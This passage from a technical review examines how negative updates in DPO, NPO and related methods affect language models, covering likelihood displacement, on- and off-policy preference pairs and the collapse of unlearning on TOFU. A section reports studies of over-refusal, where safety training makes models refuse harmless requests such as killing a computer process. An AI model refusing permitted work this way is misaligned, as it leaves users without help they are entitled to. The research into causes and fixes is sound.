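The same experiments provide the best evidence that displacement can be harmless. Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge-loss method. They tried six settings of each method and compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other competitors as training went on.

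Displacement does not always seem to be harmful. Shi and colleagues often found the highest win probability at intermediate likelihoods, rather than in the models with the highest likelihood for preferred responses and the lowest for dispreferred ones. A curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line.

Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between likelihood and answer length in either model. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because automatic judges often favour long answers. Outsiders can't fully check the results because the reward model and the test prompts are proprietary.

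Shi and colleagues also looked for signs of when the decline becomes harmful. Their main sign is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread over them. Suppose only three tokens matter at some position, and the first is the one in the preferred response.

| Stage of training | Preferred token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
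| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The preferred token loses probability throughout. It remains the most likely token through the middle stage, but by then the others have become realistic alternatives. By the late stage a different token dominates, which is roughly what the squeezing effect would cause if that token had already been the most likely. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, often peaking at about the same time as win probability.

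The hinge-loss runs got worse in a different way. Entropy among the top ten tokens kept rising, but their combined probability fell, so the models were more likely to pick tokens outside the top ten. This makes text more random and can make a model switch languages mid-answer. Developers need to track both numbers, because either one can look healthy while the model is getting worse.

Razin and colleagues note that developers have successfully used direct preference methods such as DPO to improve how models follow general instructions, and they infer that displacement may often be benign in that setting. However, Shi and colleagues point out that some developers, including those of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron, added a loss term that keeps preferred responses likely. Their success therefore doesn't show that plain DPO would have been harmless.

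### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes this behavior, called over-refusal, as a frequent result of safety training, even when every label in the training data is correct.

Similarity between prompts explains much of over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) measured how strongly learning on one type of prompt transfers to another, using a kernel like the one in Ren and Sutherland's decomposition. It traces over-refusal to pretraining, when base models learn to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes as highly similar. Training that separated the two types reduced over-refusal while preserving safety.

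*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refused harmless requests more often the closer those requests were in meaning to "refusal triggers", cues that a model has learned to associate with refusing. The paper used GPT-4o to extract these triggers. Adding harmless training examples that resembled the triggers reduced over-refusal across several training methods and model families. The paper counted refusals by keyword matching, which can misjudge borderline answers.

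Safety training doesn't always increase over-refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tested a safety method designed to spread refusal behaviour more widely through the model, which could have made over-refusal worse. Over-refusal rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B-IT but stayed the same or fell in the other models, with slight improvements in Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

These results concern safety training as a whole. Lowering the probability of compliance on harmful prompts would also lower it on harmless prompts that resemble them. Raising the probability of refusal on harmful prompts would have the same effect without any negative update, so over-refusal alone is not evidence that negative updates are at fault.

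### How training on buggy programs changed verdicts on correct ones

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured this kind of transfer in a setting where every answer is easy to check. They showed a model a short Python function and its specification. The model could answer that the function was correct, or that it was buggy and give an input on which it failed. Half of the functions were correct solutions, and the others were copies with one change that introduced a bug, such as subtracting 2 instead of 1.

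The model received a fixed reward b for answering "correct", whether or not the verdict was true. It received r for answering "buggy" if the input exposed a bug, and nothing otherwise. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, answering "buggy" on a buggy program earns an average reward of pr. Bottman and Oblomkov describe each run by the ratio pr/b, with p measured before the reinforcement learning. When the ratio is above 1, looking for a bug in a buggy program earns a higher average reward than calling the program correct.

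One run trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on buggy programs alone, at a ratio of 1.25. After ten steps, the model identified 92% of new buggy programs, compared with 26% when the training data also included correct programs. But by step 30, it classified 0% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% before training. That drop came entirely from updates on buggy programs.

To explain this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared gradients and found that an update on a buggy program shifted the model's verdict on a correct program almost as much as on other buggy programs. Training was close to shifting a single preference for "buggy" or "correct" across all programs.

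Including correct programs creates a push in the other direction. On a buggy program, the push towards "buggy" is proportional to pr − b, the difference between the average rewards for the two verdicts. On a correct program, "buggy" earns nothing and "correct" earns b, so the push is −b. If updates transfer completely and the model is equally undecided about both kinds of program, the pushes add up to

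(pr − b) − b = pr − 2b

which is positive when pr/b is above 2. Past that point, the model should start to call correct programs buggy even though they are in the training data. Using the measured gradients, Bottman and Oblomkov put the limit at about 2.15 to 2.2. They then trained the Qwen model and a Phi-3.5 model on both kinds of program, at ratios on either side of the limit.

| | Correct programs called correct, Qwen coder | Same, Phi-3.5 |
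|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| After 100 steps at a ratio of 2 | 79% | 78% |
| After 100 steps at a ratio of 3 | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the shares fell even lower within the first 40 steps, to 13% and 30%, then partly recovered. Each model was trained only once at each ratio, but both behaved as expected from the gradients.

The training used GRPO, which makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Because there were only two verdicts, making one less likely made the other more likely, so the experiment can't separate the effects of negative updates from those of positive ones. It does show how much the result depends on including examples that favour the opposite verdict. A safety dataset made up entirely of harmful requests resembles the run on buggy programs alone, because every example favours the same kind of answer. The harmless examples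 in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* serve the same purpose as the correct programs in this experiment.

### Accuracy losses after preference training

Yuan, an independent researcher (not the Yuan of the gradient-entanglement study), examined narrower skills using Qwen3.5-4B and questions about company filings. Training combined DPO with an SFT term to keep preferred responses likely, and averaged log-probabilities over tokens so that response length wouldn't decide the comparison.

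Most of the 549 training pairs matched a long analytical answer with a shortened version that left out its numbers and dates. The rest matched a correct software command with one that named the wrong tool. Yuan ran the training eight times with different random seeds and tested each model on three tasks, with 160 questions per task.

| Task | Accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
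| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Write a software command | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Sorting accuracy fell in all eight runs, to between 49% and 77%. The model sometimes chose the wrong category and sometimes invented one, with a name built from words in the question. Invented categories peaked at about 20% of answers partway through training and then fell to 11%, while wrong choices among the real categories kept increasing on average. All three tasks have a single right answer, so the number of acceptable answers can't by itself explain why accuracy dropped so sharply only on sorting. Yuan suggests sorting accuracy fell most because the task's one-label answers were least like the long responses the training favoured, but three tasks are too few to test this.

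At least 96% of the growth in the preference margin came from making the dispreferred responses less likely. The SFT term kept the preferred responses at almost their original likelihood. Yuan doesn't attribute the lost accuracy to the downward push, because DPO's push on each of the two responses and the SFT term all changed the model's parameters at once. The 96% figure describes only the growth in the margin, and the lost accuracy may have a different cause. More than a quarter of the final loss in sorting accuracy had already occurred by step 20, when the margin was still small. Some of that early loss may have come from starting at the full learning rate.

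The extraction task is an example of a harmless fall in probability. Yuan measured the log-probability per token of correct answers and of wrong answers that named a different company or section. It fell by 0.10 to 0.23 for the correct answers, depending on the run, and by 0.34 to 0.47 for the wrong ones. The correct answers became less likely overall but more likely relative to these wrong answers, and accuracy barely changed.

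Across tasks, the size of the fall in log-probability was a less reliable guide to the loss of accuracy. The log-probability of correct answers fell by 1.04 per token in the command task and 1.47 in the sorting task, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points in the command task and 30 in the sorting task. Part of this mismatch may arise because Yuan tested accuracy on a compressed version of the model but took these log-probabilities from the uncompressed one. In the compressed version, log-probability fell by 0.22 and 1.59 from step 20 to the end, which is closer to the difference in accuracy.

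The extraction results also show how easily a scoring method can make a model look damaged when it isn't. Midway through training, average accuracy was 61.6% with a scorer that required an exact match, but many of the supposed errors were differences such as "1" instead of "Item 1". With a scorer that accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

### Experiments that remove the negative updates

To find out whether negative updates harm unrelated abilities, researchers need to compare training with and without them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made such a comparison in *RL's Razor* while studying why models forget less under reinforcement learning than under SFT. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. As the model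 improved at the new task, its scores on these benchmarks stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning but fell substantially under SFT.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own fresh samples and uses negative updates. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two differences by comparing methods with every combination of them. One method was a version of reinforcement learning that reinforces correct answers and ignores incorrect ones.

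| | With negative updates | Without negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled from the model | Little forgetting | Little forgetting |
| Fixed responses | More forgetting | More forgetting |

The difference was due to the source of the responses. According to Lambert's summary, negative updates had "no discernible effect". *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that models forget less when trained on their own samples than when trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

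Lai and colleagues (2025) attributed reinforcement learning's advantage to its negative examples, which they argued protect other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues disagreed, arguing that negative examples make no difference. Neither group blames them for forgetting. But these experiments used tasks such as mathematics and tool use, so they don't rule out harm from DPO on pairs of similar refusals.

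Comparisons of forgetting also depend on how each method is tuned. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that pursuing the last gains on a new task can cause severe forgetting, both with SFT and with a variant that trains on the model's own outputs. The paper argues that developers should consider old abilities when choosing settings and checkpoints. Shenfeld and colleagues partly accounted for differences in tuning by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method achieved.

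They could also predict forgetting without testing the old abilities, by measuring the KL divergence D(reference ‖ trained) on prompts from the new task, with the original model as the reference. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, they built SFT labels that solved the task with the smallest possible divergence, and training on these caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

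This divergence equals the average drop in log-probability of the original model's own answers, by the identity from Rafailov and colleagues. In these experiments, models with a larger drop tended to lose more performance on other tasks, whether or not their training included negative updates.

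## How the choice of bad outputs changes the damage

In the forgetting experiments, the source of the training responses mattered more than whether any updates were negative. Results like these lead to the common advice to train on the model's own outputs. The source of a bad output affects side effects through two more basic properties: how probable the output already is under the model, and how similar the output's hidden embeddings are to those of the good output.

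### Likelihood and similarity

Pushing down an output that is already very unlikely risks squeezing, while pushing down one that closely resembles the good output risks displacement.

An output can have either property without the other. The table gives one possible dispreferred output for each combination when the prompt is a dangerous request and the preferred output is a refusal.

| | Unlike the preferred refusal | Similar to the preferred refusal |
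|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | A compliant answer that the model itself often gives | Another refusal sampled from the model |
| **Unlikely** | A string of random words | The same refusal with one word replaced by nonsense |

A minimally edited answer, such as the one in the bottom right cell, has a low probability in only one place. If every token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, replacing one with a token of probability 0.0001 makes the whole answer 9,000 times less likely, but lowers the average probability per token (the geometric mean) only from 0.90 to 0.86. The squeezing largely cancels at the edited position, as in the single-token case. Displacement through the shared text after the edit is a bigger concern.

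Crudely corrupted outputs, such as those with shuffled words, have the opposite problem. Almost every token in them is unlikely, and their contexts differ from the good answer's from the start, so training the model towards the good answer offsets little of the squeezing.

### Making bad responses likelier before DPO

To test whether a low starting likelihood of the dispreferred responses does harm, Ren and Sutherland changed that likelihood and kept the preference pairs the same. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The ordinary pipeline ran two epochs of SFT on the preferred responses, followed by DPO. The extended pipeline ran SFT on both responses, which made the dispreferred ones much more likely, followed by the same DPO. They then used GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to compare the resulting models' answers to about 1,000 test questions.

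| Epochs of DPO | Extended pipeline's win rate, judged by ChatGPT | Same, judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Before DPO, the extended model was slightly worse, which makes sense because it had just learned to imitate worse answers. After DPO it was better, as the squeezing account predicts, though Claude's comparisons showed little difference at two epochs. In both judges' comparisons, the extended model was also better after four epochs than after two or six.

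The ordinary pipeline also improved the model's answers. After four epochs of DPO, they beat the model's pre-DPO answers in 67% of comparisons according to ChatGPT and 64% according to Claude. This improvement occurred despite squeezing, which may have limited it.

The extended pipeline also had twice as many SFT examples and the same number of epochs, so some of its advantage may come from extra training. A control run that replaced the bad responses with additional good ones would help separate the effect of the bad responses from that of the extra training.

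Running SFT on both responses in a pair before preference training suits only some datasets. Ren and Sutherland point out that both responses are often reasonably good, so this step makes a wider range of acceptable answers more likely. If the bad outputs were instructions for making a weapon, the same step would teach the model to write them.

### Weakening the push on easy negatives

Another option is to keep the same bad outputs but push less hard against those that are already unlikely. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images or describes them. They call a bad response an easy negative if the model already assigns it almost no probability.

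DPO gives a pair of responses less weight as training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. This doesn't reliably reduce the weight on rejected responses that were extremely unlikely from the start, because the weight depends on how much training has changed the pair's relative probability, and so is initially the same for every pair.

Zhang and colleagues add a "cooling weight" that depends on the bad response's current likelihood:

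w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor) / τ)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the bad response, ℓ_floor is the level below which it counts as easy, and τ sets how gradual the transition is. With a floor of −3 and τ = 0.5, for example, the weight is 0.98 when ℓ is −1 and 0.02 when ℓ is −5. The loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(β(Δ⁺ − wΔ⁻))

where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities since the start of DPO. When w is close to zero, making the bad response even rarer barely reduces the loss. The main way left to reduce it is to make the good response more likely.

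The cooling weight resembles the unlikelihood loss, whose push on a token also weakens as the token becomes less likely. But the cooling weight uses an average over the whole response, so it would hardly weaken the push on one very unlikely token in an otherwise likely answer.

The method also has a preparatory SFT stage with what Zhang and colleagues call gentle negatives. It trains on good responses and adds the penalty

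λ × max(0, C − [−log p(bad response)])

The formula applies a negative update only while the bad response's probability is above exp(−C). This doesn't match their description of it as stopping the model from dismissing bad responses too early. It also differs from Ren and Sutherland's extra SFT, which makes bad responses more likely.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, averaging each result over five runs. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the model scored 84.9 before training, 84.9 after ordinary DPO, 86.2 after SFT and 89.6 with the new method. On COCO image captions, scored by similarity to human captions, the corresponding results were 128.8, 136.9, 136.5 and 142.6. The new method differs from ordinary DPO in several ways, including the preparatory stage and a greater use of on-policy negatives. After removing one component at a time, Zhang and colleagues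 concluded that the cooling weight was the main source of the gains.

### Comparing on-policy and off-policy pairs

On-policy sampling deals with the likelihood problem directly, since a model rarely produces responses to which it assigns very low probability. Other factors also matter, so on-policy pairs don't always work better.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that a model's own responses are not always the best training data. They trained three models with DPO on either each model's own responses or existing ones from UltraFeedback, and labeled both kinds with the same preference model. They measured quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, adjusted for answer length.

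| Starting model | On-policy pairs | Off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round of off-policy DPO | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Zephyr did better with other models' responses in the first round and with its own in the second. Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into an early stage, when a model needs diverse responses, and a later stage, when it needs high-quality ones. This explanation partly restates the results, although the paper also proposes a way to tell which stage a model is in.

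*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar reversal. A Mistral model with little post-training did better when trained on pairs of responses from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on pairs of its own responses, while the opposite was true for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

These experiments changed the source of both responses in each pair. A weak model's best sample may still be a poor answer, so off-policy data can produce better results by supplying better preferred responses, even if its dispreferred responses cause more squeezing.

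*3D-Properties* varies the source of the preferred and dispreferred responses separately. The on-policy pairs were the best and worst of eight solutions that the model wrote to each mathematics problem, as judged by GPT-4. The off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy dispreferred responses came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the share of test answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks.

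| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

In the smaller model, the source of the bad responses mattered more than the source of the good ones. Switching to off-policy bad responses lowered the score by 8.8 points when the good responses were on-policy and by 6.0 when they were off-policy, leaving both runs below the starting model. This is what the squeezing account predicts. But in the larger model, the same switch lowered the score by 3.0 points in one case and raised it by 2.4 in the other. The two kinds of bad response may also have contained different mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of likelihood.

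The task also affects which source of pairs works better. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy pairs, keeping the algorithm and the number of pairs fixed. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs gave a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate on mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0). Off-policy pairs did better on creative writing (by 2.9 points) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Over all prompts, the two win rates were 27.3% and 27.9%, and an equal mixture reached 29.4%. Each category is only part of an 805-question benchmark, so the smaller differences could be noise.

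### How much the bad response matters to quality

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of one response in each preference pair while holding the other fixed. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the preferred response was the best of the five, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% as the quality of the dispreferred response varied. When the dispreferred response was the worst of the five, improving the preferred response raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

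This supports the idea that off-policy data often helps by providing better preferred responses. The tiers differ in reward score, and Pan and colleagues didn't sort responses by likelihood or similarity, so the choice of bad response could still matter for side effects.

They also study a setup in which the preferred responses stay fixed and each dispreferred response is a fresh sample from the current model. They prove that, for small β, DPO in this setup is approximately SFT on the preferred responses plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

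With on-policy sampling, the negative updates nearly vanish because they cancel on average. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1. A step of size s against A lowers A's logit by 0.1s and raises B's by 0.1s. A step against B lowers B's logit by 0.9s and raises A's by 0.9s. Since the model samples A nine times as often, the average change is zero. Steps against rarer answers change the logits more, but they happen proportionally less often because the model rarely samples those answers.

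The experimental results matched the theory. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same preferred responses. On another dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The cancellation requires fresh, unselected samples, so it fails if a reward model picks out the worst ones or if developers keep using old samples after the model has changed.

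A small amount of on-policy data may be enough to help. Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy dispreferred responses into an off-policy dataset. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with a 10% share of on-policy responses, and was 39.2% with a 20% share. When the preferred responses were poor, the 10% mixture added only about two points. With good preferred responses, the 10% mixture lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 58.6 to 56.7.

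### When on-policy pairs make refusals better or worse

In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, on-policy pairs caused catastrophic displacement, while the off-policy gold pairs didn't. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts and compared several ways of building the pairs:

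- the model's own best and worst responses, as ranked by a reward model;
- a response from GPT-4o, a larger model or a human-labelled dataset as the preferred one, with the model's own response as the dispreferred one;
- the best and worst responses from a pool of 6 or 11 models.

They then measured how often the models gave a fully harmful answer to 100 test attacks. Training on the model's own responses gave the lowest rate in every model family. The pools gave the next lowest, and using a stronger model's response as the preferred one gave the highest. But the methods' average scores on five general benchmarks differed by at most two points in the three models for which the main text gives results.

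Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of pairing with GPT-4o to differences between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own. The bad responses in those pairs came from the model itself, so their being unlikely can't explain the failure. A simple linear classifier could easily tell the two sources apart, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. The model could have reduced the loss by learning GPT-4o's style without learning which content was safe. So although near-identical responses make displacement more likely, responses that differ in irrelevant ways can teach the wrong distinction.

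The two safety experiments may have had different results because their pairs contained different kinds of responses. Most pairs in the refusal experiment contained two refusals, and it made little difference whether the preferred one was chosen by a reward model or at random. Wang and colleagues started from models with only basic SFT and paired the extremes of several samples, which probably produced more pairs that differed in safety. The gold pairs did differ in safety, and because they came from a varied group of models, writing style was probably a poor predictor of the label.

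On this reading, on-policy sampling reduces the likelihood risk but can increase the similarity risk, especially when a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Li and Khashabi note earlier reports that a model's samples often share an opening. A developer can keep the samples and avoid the worst pairs by checking that the two responses in each pair differ in the behaviour the training is meant to change.

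### Weaker models, corruptions and revisions

An easy way to get bad outputs is to take them from a weaker model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the score to 63.2, so the gain depended on which model's answers were labeled as better. SFT on the model's own answers lowered the score to 62.7.

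In a larger test, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, so both responses were off-policy and neither came from a strong model. The trained model matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, although Tülu 3's preference data relied on much larger models and GPT-4o ratings. Off-policy bad outputs therefore don't have to damage general abilities, even when they come from a different model family.

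Geng and colleagues found that once the preferred responses are about as good as the model's own, the size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses matters most. Pan and colleagues found only a small benefit from widening that gap. Both findings can be true if a clear gap is necessary but widening it further helps little. Pan and colleagues interpret their own results this way.

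In a simpler experiment, training made a model far overshoot the preferred response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it averaged 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training with the preference reversed lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

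The probability moved to outputs far from both responses in the pair, along the direction in which the two differed. This helps if they differ in accuracy. If corrupting a response introduces an accidental difference, such as shorter sentences or a missing full stop, the model may exaggerate that difference instead.

Targeted revision gives more control over how the preferred and dispreferred responses differ. Pan and colleagues cite work in which a separate model improves the trained model's own answer. The improved version becomes the preferred response, and the original can serve as the dispreferred one. The original has a high probability under the trained model, which wrote it, and the pair differs mainly in what the revision fixed. But the two responses may share most of their text, so displacement is still a risk. Inserting an error into a good answer creates a similar pair, and the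 bad response then also contains an unlikely token.

### Training differently on small-margin pairs

Developers often discard pairs whose responses received nearly equal ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep these pairs but remove the negative update. Their method, MixDPO, sorts all pairs from the largest rating gap to the smallest, applies DPO to those with a gap of at least 0.5, and then applies ordinary SFT to the preferred responses of the rest. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fell below the threshold.

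In MixDPO, a pair is easy when its two responses have very different ratings, whereas in the vision-language work a negative is easy when it has a very low probability. MixDPO's "difficult" pairs are therefore not the counterpart of those easy negatives.

The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only, before preference training | 3.7% |
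| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by a CHES filter | 8.1% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by a CHES filter | 6.2% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1 | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.8% |

MixDPO also beat a run with the same DPO stage that dropped the difficult pairs, so training on the preferred responses in those pairs helped. But the benefit is sensitive to which pairs are treated as difficult. A higher threshold sends more pairs to SFT and removes the gain. When Pang and colleagues swapped the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next most difficult tenth, the win rate dropped to 8.7%, which suggests that noisy ratings could undo the improvement. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a model, MixDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO (16.6% versus 20.4%).

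The results are also weaker evidence about displacement than the method's motivation suggests. When Pang and colleagues measured the distance between responses with a separate embedding model, pairs with smaller rating gaps tended to be further apart, the opposite of what they expected. Two very different answers can be equally good. When they used embedding distance instead of ratings to choose the pairs for SFT, the win rate was 8.8%, slightly below that of ordinary DPO.

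CHES filtering raised refusal rates in the safety experiment but lowered the win rate on general instructions. If displacement is mostly benign there, the filter removes useful data for little benefit.

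## Collapse in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning has a stricter goal than preference training. The model should behave as if it had never been trained on the forget set, the text to be removed. Retraining without that text would achieve this exactly but is too expensive for a large model, so developers modify the trained model instead. The retrained model remains the standard of comparison. If someone asked it about a private person who appeared only in the forget set, its answer would still be fluent, but the facts in it would be guesses. Its other abilities would be intact.

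### Why gradient ascent overshoots

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe gradient ascent as approximately reversing the training that taught the model the forget set. The reversal needs a stopping point, but the loss, log p(y | x), has no lower bound, so minimizing it never reaches one.

Suppose a model gives an author's correct genre a probability p of 0.95, and a retrained model would give it 0.05 by guessing. Unlearning should then stop when p falls to 0.05. With any loss on log p, the gradient on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.05 at the start to 0.95 at the stopping point, so the gradient becomes 19 times larger.

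Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same problem by writing the gradient of log p as (1/p) × ∇p. They attribute most of the excess to the factor 1/p, which is 20 when p is 0.05 and 10,000 when p is 0.0001. Because ∇p shrinks roughly in proportion to p, this factor keeps the push on the token's own logit roughly constant when it would otherwise fade. All texts share the model's parameters, so further steps against an already improbable text keep changing the predictions on other texts.

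Wang and colleagues estimated this damage by taking the inner product of two gradients, one from the forgetting loss and one from the ordinary loss on other data. In a run of about 60 steps on Llama-2-7B, the predicted damage was concentrated between steps 20 and 40 and was about as large as the predicted forgetting. It was larger in the first third of the network's layers than in the later ones.

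### The collapse on TOFU

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test in which the retrained model takes little compute to produce. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the models learn about them only from fine-tuning, so a fresh copy fine-tuned on just the remaining authors serves as the standard of comparison.

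Model utility, one of the benchmark's two main scores, is the harmonic mean of nine measurements. These are three kinds of score on each of three sets of questions, which cover the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and world facts. A single very low measurement pulls the harmonic mean close to zero. Eight measurements of 0.9 and one of 0.01 give a utility of 0.08, although their ordinary average is 0.80. A utility near zero therefore shows only that at least one measurement has collapsed.

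Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one on the forget set, using the probabilities each assigns to correct answers relative to incorrect ones. A value above 0.05 means there is no statistically significant difference between the two models. A model fails the test if it forgets too little, and it can also fail if unlearning changes it too much.

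When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent on the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then dropped drastically. On the larger tasks, forget quality never reached 0.05. Utility fell quickly to zero and the models began to write gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Stopping early can avoid this, but the right time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

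Maini and colleagues also tried adding a retain loss. Their Gradient Difference method subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on retained examples. Another version replaces the loss on retained examples with a KL divergence that keeps the model's next-token predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. Both helped, but models still produced gibberish on all the question sets after as few as two epochs. In one KL run, the answer to a question about an author's plans started sensibly but ended by repeating the word "running".

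These retain terms can fail because the combined loss improves whenever log-probability falls more on the forget set than on the retain set. If the average loss rises by 50 on the forget set and by 20 on the retain set, the Gradient Difference loss improves by 30. A loss without a lower bound can therefore outweigh almost any penalty. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang and colleagues found that gradient ascent with a KL term reduced Llama-2-7B's utility from 0.63 to 0.54 on the 1% task and left it at zero on the 5% and 10% tasks.

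The gibberish is itself a failure to unlearn, because a retrained model gets the facts about forgotten authors wrong but still writes coherent sentences about them. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) compared models' answers about these authors with the true ones. Most answers from the standard methods were nonsense, so they shared far fewer words with the true answers than the retrained model's did.

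### NPO as DPO without the preferred response

Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, starts from the DPO loss. A forget set contains only text to avoid, so NPO treats each text as a dispreferred response and deletes the preferred one from the formula. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, here the model before unlearning. With a scaling factor of 2/β, the loss becomes

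NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Since r can't fall below zero, neither can the loss. Differentiating it gives

∇(NPO loss) = w × ∇ log p(y | x), with w = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight w. At the start, r and w are both 1, so the first step is the same in both methods. The table shows what happens later with β = 0.1. The second column converts the log-ratio into the average change per token (a geometric mean) for a 50-token text.

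| log r | Average token probability, relative to the start | Weight, gradient ascent | Weight, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 82% | 1 | 0.54 |
| −20 | 67% | 1 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 37% | 1 | 0.013 |

The unlikelihood loss also fades, but its strength depends on a token's absolute probability, whereas NPO's weight depends on how much the text's probability has changed since unlearning began. NPO can therefore act at full strength on a long text whose probability was tiny to begin with.

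The weight also depends on the length of the text, because log r is a sum over tokens. NPO almost stops lowering a text's probability at a log-ratio of −50. A 200-token text reaches that log-ratio when its tokens have lost an average of 22% of their probability, but a 10-token text reaches it only when its tokens have lost an average of more than 99%.

A smaller β makes the weight fade more slowly. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent, so β determines how well the method protects against collapse.

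### How fast the two methods drift

Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves a model away from its starting point much faster than NPO does. Their theorem covers logistic regression with two classes, where the inputs are fixed vectors and training changes one vector of parameters. It assumes that

- there are no more forget examples than parameters;
- the input vectors are linearly independent and almost at right angles to one another;
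- the lengths of the inputs and of the initial parameter vector are bounded;
- training uses plain gradient descent, with a step size of at most 1 for NPO.

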